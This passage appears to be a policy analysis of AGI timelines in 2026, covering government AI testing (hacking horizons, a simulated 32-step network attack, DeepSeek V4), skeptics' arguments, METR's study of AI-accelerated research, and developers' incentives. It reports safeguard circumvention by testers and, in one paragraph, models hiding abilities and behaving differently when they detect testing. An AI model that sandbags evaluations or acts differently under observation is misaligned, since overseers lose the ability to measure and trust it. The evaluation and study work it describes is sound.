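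In the introduction, UK AISI wrote that it was "plausible that in the coming years" these trends would lead to capabilities widely acknowledged as AGI, which it defined as matching or surpassing people across most cognitive tasks. This is the closest either institute has come to a timeline, but it gives no year or probability, and the warning against treating the report as a forecast follows soon after. An official who quotes the statement without the warning would give grade 1 authority to something that nobody measured.

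### Doubling times for hacking tasks

UK AISI also used METR's method to estimate time horizons for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over two years, horizons would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

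Part of the difference may come from the starting date. The trends report's data begin in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. But the faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when the institute left out one model at a time. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software.

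Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to measure how much better, because the testers need some failures to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos completed all six on every attempt.

The institute made the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. Without it, the new models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them. The human times are also rough, because testers timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, including few of the longest ones, and relied on estimates for the rest.

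Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the government's independent testing showed these abilities "advancing much faster than we expected". This is some of the best evidence that a test changed what officials believed, because he referred to an earlier expectation and cited grade 1 evidence as the reason for revising it. However, his department may have drafted the statement, and the expectation was about hacking rather than AGI.

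### The simulated network attack

Short tasks test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also built a simulated company network where a model tries to complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and testers count how many steps it completes.

Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

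Ten attempts are too few to show on their own that the later version was better. If both versions were equally capable, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about 37 percent of the time, given 9 successes in their 20 combined attempts. The second simulation also points to an improvement, but it too had only ten attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger of the two versions as the one that Anthropic gave to partner companies on April 7. UK AISI's first published results were therefore for a weaker model than the one those companies were already using. Anyone who relied on those results to judge whether the alarm was justified would have somewhat underestimated Mythos.

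However, both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defenses.

### Tests without the developer's cooperation

CAISI can test many Chinese models without needing their developers to grant it access, because the developers publish them for anyone to download. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips using the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up properly.

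NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* combines nine benchmarks in five fields, using a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

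CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. It calculated that the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report implied a gap of only about two months. On familiar tests the model nearly matched Opus 4.6, scoring 90 percent against 91 on a set of graduate-level science questions, for example. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44 percent against 60. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

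DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The test therefore placed V4 two to five months further behind than DeepSeek had, not six months as the comparison above suggests.

CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI's role in publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones. The department benefits from a finding that America leads, but the result is close to outside estimates of a lead of about seven months, and others could repeat much of the test because DeepSeek's model is public.

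UK AISI found a smaller gap when it tested downloadable models on hacking alone. The best one trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. David Sacks's prediction in the spring that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months was reasonable if Chinese developers keep up that pace. Such a forecast is much easier to make than one for AGI, because other developers have already built models with those abilities.

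### How developers' claims held up

| Claim | Government result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos is a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | First to finish the 32-step attack, on an undefended network | Partly confirmed |
| DeepSeek: V4 is 3 to 6 months behind the frontier | About 8 months behind | Lowered |
| Several developers: safeguards block harmful requests | UK AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested | Lowered |

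Epoch AI's review combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including UK AISI's, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it has been told about. It is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. Companies using it reported far more of them, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

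The evidence on the third claim is also more mixed than the table shows. UK AISI needed 10 minutes to get around one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to get around those of a system released six months later.

Cases in which a government test clearly exceeded a developer's claim are harder to find. Developers want their models to look capable and know how to get the best performance from them, while the institutes often test with simpler tools and tighter limits. CAISI notes that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for this reason. A government score below a developer's is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration unless the two tests used similar conditions.

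### Whether officials waited for the tests of Mythos

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned bank executives about Mythos on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). GZERO Media had dated the meeting April 10, when news of it was spreading. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett confirming that the two men "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

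| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before April 7 | Anthropic briefs senior US officials |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos; Bessent and Powell warn the banks |
| After April 7 | UK AISI publishes its first results |
| April 14 | Politico reports that CAISI is testing Mythos |
| May | UK AISI publishes results for the stronger version |
| June | Epoch AI reviews the public evidence; Trump signs his order on AI security |

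No independent results were public when the bankers met. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, in a report carried by RTÉ as *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. That briefing is the most likely explanation for how the Treasury could react on the same day. A week later, CAISI was still "actively testing" the model's hacking ability, according to a Politico story cited in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026).

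Officials may have had private results. UK AISI describes its first tests as "pre-deployment", so it had a version of Mythos before Anthropic's partners did, and it could have told Washington what it found. CAISI may also have begun testing well before the press heard about it. There is no public evidence that either institute's findings reached Bessent, so he probably based his warning on grade 4 evidence. By the time Trump signed his order in June, he and his advisers could have read UK AISI's results for both versions.

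### Why the tests can't check a timeline

Both institutes concentrate on abilities that matter for security, such as hacking, biology and chemistry. AGI would also need many abilities that neither institute tests. UK AISI replies that METR has found similar trends in other fields, such as mathematics and competitive programming, but problems in those fields have clear right answers, unlike much of the work people do.

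Testers also have little time. In one experiment, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in stages, and the same model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The American framework gives officials up to 30 days to run all their tests on a model, while developers and customers can keep finding better ways to use it for years. UK AISI says that it may underestimate what models can do. This does less harm to a trend than to a single result, as long as the institute underestimates every model by about the same amount. The amount probably varies, though, because the newest models benefit most from higher token limits.

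A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. UK AISI has shown that models can hide an ability when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that did this without being told to. No model wrote about planning to do so, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The institute acknowledges that its method would miss a model that kept such a plan out of its written reasoning.

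Even a perfect test would leave out most of what a forecaster needs. When AGI arrives depends on what companies will train next, what their unfinished experiments show, and how much of the research their models already do. An institute sees a model only once the developer decides to share it. UK AISI could not have predicted Mythos from its own trend, but Anthropic's staff presumably knew months earlier that something unusual was coming. The institute acknowledged that its evidence doesn't show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". It is working on harder tests, including simulations with active defenders, which should help it measure more accurately what models can do at the time of testing.

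Finally, some people have worked for both the testers and the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to Goldman. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, but the administration dismissed him within days, and unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them of his appointment. Governments can hardly avoid hiring from the companies, because few other people have worked on frontier models.

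The greater danger is probably that such people would bring the industry's expectations with them, rather than that they would falsify a score. A researcher who already thought AGI was three years away is likely to see a steep curve as confirmation. Private tests and benchmarks chosen in advance protect the scores from this bias, but not the conclusions people draw from them. Outsiders can correct a biased conclusion if they can see the results, but since June nobody outside the government and the companies has been able to see CAISI's results for new American models.

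## Skeptics who argued against near-term AGI

Government institutes measured what models could do, but skeptics disputed what such results meant for AGI. Some skeptics testified to the Senate, and two worked in the White House in 2025. Skeptics made four main arguments: language models lack parts of intelligence, good test scores don't carry over to real work, new technology spreads slowly, and talk of AGI distracts governments from harm AI is already doing. Only the first two are directly about when AGI will arrive.

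### Missing parts of intelligence

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long argued that language models lack abilities that even animals have. In his view, they have no reliable model of how the physical world behaves, have little lasting memory, and plan poorly. He doesn't expect systems trained mainly to predict text to gain these abilities by growing larger. But he is more skeptical of language models than of AGI. Yoshua Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that LeCun, too, expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades.

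In talks that year LeCun added some arithmetic. If a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each token and never recovers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

At an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model never recovers from an error. Mathematicians find and fix mistakes in long proofs, and models that reason at length before answering can often do the same. Long proofs are where the argument has failed most clearly. Williams (November 2026), a skeptic about imminent superintelligence, wrote in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others had independently verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had found with Claude. Earlier that year,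 AI had produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve another Millennium Prize problem. These successes don't refute LeCun's point about the physical world, because a proof requires no knowledge of how physical objects behave.

Gary Marcus has argued for years that developers need to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Williams says responsible skeptics should avoid confident predictions of that kind. Marcus can be partly defended, because today's models write and run programs and check proofs with software that follows strict rules, which is close to what he recommended. But anyone who took his title to mean that progress would soon stop was wrong.

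Professional forecasters did badly on the same question. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

Skeptics could still point to a survey of nearly 500 researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites this survey. It is good evidence that researchers expected AGI to need new ideas, but weaker evidence that they thought AGI was far away, since they may have expected those ideas to come soon.

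### Test scores and real work

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best recent case that benchmarks are misleading. He compared the length of tasks that forecasters expect AI to complete, based on extrapolations from METR's tests, with the length of tasks it completes in research work at OpenAI and Google. He concluded that the extrapolations greatly overestimated what AI could do at both companies.

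Such a gap would delay AGI, but perhaps not for long. If the extrapolated horizons are 32 times as long as the real ones, horizons on real work need five doublings to make up the difference. That would take about 15 months at the rate METR has measured since 2024, or nearly three years at its older, slower rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon on real work at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, forecasters have overestimated the growth rate as well as the starting point.

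The data cover only four months, though, and come from the companies. Employees may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down even as their ability rises. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail than OpenAI.

### Slow spread through the economy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people and organizations work, which takes years. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity rose only decades later, once they had redesigned their buildings and production lines. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades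 too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

An official could accept this argument and still expect AGI in 2028. The date would matter less, though, because the economy of 2035 might look fairly familiar either way. In 2025, Vice President Vance reasoned similarly about bank tellers, apparently without needing a view on AGI.

The government's own record supports the argument that new AI models take time to come into wide use. CISA, for example, still lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview two weeks after Anthropic announced it. But the same episode shows the argument's limits, because one attacker with a capable model can do damage long before most companies have adopted it. AI research is another exception, since a developer can give its own staff a new model the day it works.

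Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Markets have the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, economic data will lag years behind what AI can do, so the absence of major economic change is poor evidence that AGI is far off.

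### AGI as a distraction

The AI Now Institute objects to the AGI debate itself. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", an idea so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's climate impact by arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway, so AGI is the best hope. It also argues that the race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It points to the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning, since the program spent a billion dollars pursuing general advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals.

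Others kept making versions of this argument in 2026. Bryson predicted in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (September 2026) that AI would not "launch" within six months, and said the real dangers in that period were political, such as the American elections. Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. TVW, Washington state's public affairs network, reported in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that skeptics also worry that rules written for a doomsday scenario could favor the largest companies. It quoted LeCun, who thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI".

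Whether AGI is a distraction depends on when it will arrive. If it is three years away, officials have good reason to spend time on it, so this argument needs support from one of the first two arguments. The events of 2026 also only partly fit it. The White House tightened its policy because of hacking, a present danger, without endorsing anyone's date for AGI. But it gave hacking far more attention than bias or surveillance, which critics such as AI Now also care about.

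### Testimony and advice

Marcus sat beside Sam Altman at the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, and suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. He spent more of his time on the harm that unreliable systems could do now. He asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's for drugs, a comparison Kevin Hassett made and then dropped three years later. Altman wanted licensing. Because the two men gave similar advice, the senators had little reason to settle which of them was right about when AGI would arrive.

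LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee as Meta's chief AI scientist on September 19, 2023. He argued mainly that companies should be able to release models openly, as Meta did. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, also testified. He argues in his research that countries gain more from spreading a technology widely than from inventing it first. Senators had therefore encountered the diffusion argument well before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

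Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters in London on November 30 that there was no chance of AGI in the next 12 months and that it could take many decades, Reuters reported. He was speaking to the press, so there is no record of whether any minister was persuaded. He also thought people should work on safety now, a view that a listener worried about AGI could have shared.

AI Now had closer access, though earlier. In 2021 Lina Khan, President Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, took on three advisers with ties to the institute. One of them, Amba Kak, testified to a House committee in October 2023 as AI Now's executive director.

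| Skeptic | Date or view given | What they wanted from government |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | Perhaps 50 years | An agency and safety reviews before release |
| LeCun, September 2023 | A few years to a couple of decades, according to Bengio | Freedom to release models openly |
| Smith, November 2023 | Not within 12 months, possibly many decades | Work on safety now |
| AI Now, 2025 | Disputes that AGI is a useful idea | Curbs on large AI companies |
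| Sacks and Krishnan, 2025 | Not imminent | Light regulation and competition with China |

### Skeptics in the White House

Two of the skeptics, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were themselves the administration's AI advisers. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people often quoted them together. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, does this too. But the two men made different claims. Sacks wrote that the doomers had been wrong to expect one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind. Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

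Disappointment with GPT-5 could refute a forecast that it would be AGI, but not forecasts of AGI in 2027, which still had more than a year to run. The blog post *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* complained that officials who dismissed "imminent" AGI meant a very narrow window when pressed, yet planned as if AGI were certainly decades away. The disappointment was also partly about the launch. Lovely writes that GPT-5 got the best benchmark results at the time, but that technical faults and OpenAI's sudden withdrawal of its older models overshadowed this.

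For several months events favored the advisers. At the end of 2025, *AI 2027*'s forecasters pushed back their dates for the scenario, which Marcus had already called "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo now said "around 2030" and that his group's revised date for superintelligence was 2034.

Mythos ended that period in April 2026. Sacks said the model was no existential threat if everyone did "what they're supposed to do", but many small banks and water plants can't easily do that. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Sarkari Forms reposted, AI safety advocates cheered the proposed order on reviewing models as a rebuttal of Sacks's approach. The proposed order was a response to hacking, so it contradicted his hands-off policy but not his view of AGI.

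### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Sacks had argued that no model was improving itself and pulling ahead of the others. The best test of that claim so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let outside researchers see internal data and interview staff.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

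Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which Naam also criticizes. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

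The assessment is grade 3. Outsiders can check less of it than usual because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). One skeptic responded that the report "is missing too much" (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)).

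Even if METR's figures are right, they don't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Suppose that every gain in AI's ability lets a company make a further gain *r* times as large with the same computers. If *r* is 0.5, a gain of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If *r* is more than 1, each gain is bigger than the last, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. METR found that AI is speeding up research, so *r* is probably above zero, but it did not establish that *r* is above 1.

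In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He had heard economists object that a shortage of computers for experiments would cancel out the extra labor. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest form of this objection, but the shortage could still appear later, and he considers a runaway process "far from inevitable". METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

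Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers the main point in dispute to be whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AGI. People with long timelines often grant that AI will get good at AI research, but doubt that it can then quickly master fields where data are scarce and success is hard to define. METR's study of one company's research provided no evidence on whether it can.

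The skeptics' claim that AI isn't improving itself is now hard to defend without qualification. A weaker claim still holds, that nobody has yet shown a self-improvement loop that keeps accelerating without people. At Anthropic, people still do most of the directing and use models mainly as assistants.

### Who changed their mind

In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on November 19 in Defense One, which covers the military, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027 because AI was speeding up research. A Pentagon official could easily think the headline quoted a skeptic admitting error, but it doesn't identify who was wrong or about what. This matters because the best-documented revisions that month came from people who already expected AGI fairly soon.

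The largest revision came from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who in August had given a 50 percent chance of one before 2029, also moved to 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Eleven months before this update, the same group had moved its forecasts to later dates, so an official might reasonably wait for the next update before treating this one as settled.

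In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that METR's own team was also surprised, as it had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi welcomed the shorter forecasts but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

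Skeptics changed their views less. Mother Jones found that some people who had doubted such arguments had "partially changed tune". Williams still doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but concedes that the best skeptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. Tadepalli moved the other way. After writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, he became less comfortable with his position as he reflected on it and saw new evidence.

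### Why their influence rose and fell

Skeptics had the most influence when they held office, and they did not gain that influence by argument. Trump's advisers wanted few rules and a fast race with China, and the view that AGI was distant made that policy easier to defend. AI Now was at least as skeptical about AGI but wanted to restrain the companies, so it found an audience at Khan's FTC but little welcome from Republicans. As the table shows, skeptics who agree that AGI is far away can want opposite policies, which makes it hard for them to act as a group.

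Skeptics also had a harder time demonstrating their case. An executive can show a minister a new model, while a skeptic can only show the model's mistakes, which the developer may fix within months. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post from April 2025, relied partly on models' low scores on two sets of abstract puzzles, and models have since done far better on both. Arguments that hold up longer, such as the history of electric motors, are much less vivid.

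GPT-5 was the closest thing skeptics had to a public demonstration of their case, and it helped them mostly because officials who already doubted AGI were in a position to use it. Skeptics outside government won one concession a few months later, when the European Commission backed away from von der Leyen's forecast after scientists objected. The scientists had challenged a specific sentence with a traceable source, which is easier to dispute than a general expectation that AGI is coming.

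By November 2026, the people with access to officials were contradicting the skeptics. Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun had worked at Meta when he testified three years earlier. In December, President Trump was still refusing to slow AI down, as skeptics preferred, although most of them had left the White House.

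## Developers' incentives to overstate or understate timelines

AI executives had more access to officials than most skeptics did, and far more money at stake in what officials believed. They have incentives to say that AGI is near, but also to say that it is distant or that progress is fast but harmless, and one company can have all of these incentives at once.

### Which way each interest pushes

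| Interest | Forecast it favors | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising capital | AGI soon | Frontier developers |
| Public support for power plants and chip factories | AGI soon | Frontier developers and chip sellers |
| Keeping advanced chips from China | AGI soon | American developers |
| Rules that smaller rivals can't afford | AGI soon, and dangerous | The largest developers |
| Avoiding regulation, lawsuits and public alarm | AGI distant | All developers |
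| Selling chips abroad | Fast progress, little danger | Nvidia |
| Freedom to release models openly | AGI distant, or little danger | Meta in 2023, DeepSeek |

Developers' need for capital is probably their strongest incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors will fund this spending more readily if they expect AI to do a large share of the world's work within a few years.

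Short timelines also strengthen the case for export controls. Controls can delay a rival by some years, which could decide who gets AGI first if it is three years away, but if it is 25 years away, the rival has time to build its own chip industry. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk interview after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in every field.

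Critics often suspect developers of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). The industry's history offers limited support for this charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. AI may be an exception, since Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

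On the other hand, developers who want to avoid regulation have an incentive to give longer timelines, because an official who thinks AGI is decades off has little reason to require licenses. Companies have also spent heavily to avoid rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes expectations that Meta's political action committees and a separate one, Leading the Future, would win friendly rules for the industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among Leading the Future's first donors. Liability is another reason to avoid predicting short timelines, since a company that tells officials a dangerous model is a year away will struggle to tell a court later that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

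Until October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have had no license to the resulting technology. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to put off that declaration. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2023 that AGI could take many decades. He may have been right, but his company had a financial interest in the question, just as Sam Altman's did.

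### Chip sellers and companies that release open models

Nvidia gains when people expect rapid progress, because developers then buy more chips. In March 2024 Jensen Huang said that within about five years AI would do well on any test people can take. But Nvidia loses when officials conclude that AI is too dangerous for China to have. By late 2026 Congress was considering three bills that would track Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of its Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic and OpenAI supported all three. Huang's optimism about the technology and his warning to G20 ministers against messages based on fear both fit Nvidia's interest closely.

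A company that releases a model openly can't take it back, so it has reason to deny that dangerous AI is close. Meta was in this position when Yann LeCun testified in 2023. In October 2026 it also needed capital and was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). In November its chief AI officer announced that superintelligence was arriving. Meta's interests had clearly changed since 2023, but the timing doesn't show that he wrote the announcement for investors.

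### How experts think companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture in the United States. Capture means that an industry bends regulation toward its own benefit at the public's expense. The experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | Experts who named it (of 17) | What it involves |
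|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems officials work on |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

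The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The first two outcomes are easier to get from officials who think AGI is distant. Only the third fits the common suspicion that talk of imminent AGI draws attention away from present harms.

The counts show how many experts named a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample is also small, and the experts were judging other people's motives. Still, a forecast could plausibly influence officials through agenda-setting, because an executive can make AGI a subject of discussion without persuading anyone of a date. This is easier when officials lack their own expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they are ignorant turn to large technology companies, which "are not disinterested".

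### What investors, officials and staff heard

Officials can judge a forecast from someone with a stake in it by asking whether that person tells everyone the same thing, whether their earlier forecasts came true, whether they stand to lose anything, and whether the claim goes against their own interests.

Investors can sue over false statements, so what a company tells them is a useful comparison with what it tells officials. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Anthropic's prospectus describes "Powerful AI" as still to come and lists nearly the same abilities as the company's 2025 submission to the White House.

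Anthropic was less consistent about the danger. In its prospectus it acknowledged possible "catastrophic or existential risks", but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played them down. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if that failed. It told officials that the same process was a reason to slow down. Both messages imply fast progress, so the difference casts more doubt on how cautious Anthropic will be than on whether it believes its forecasts.

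The largest inconsistency was over what the government should do. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. The draft would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). It would also override some state rules, though in June the company had said that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*).

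In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into bill text. Another explanation, less flattering but unrelated to shutting out rivals, is that Anthropic wanted a judge between itself and the White House. It had good reason to, because the administration had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, made a similar point about mistrust of the executive branch, though he thought the bill was weaker in key ways than one already before the House.

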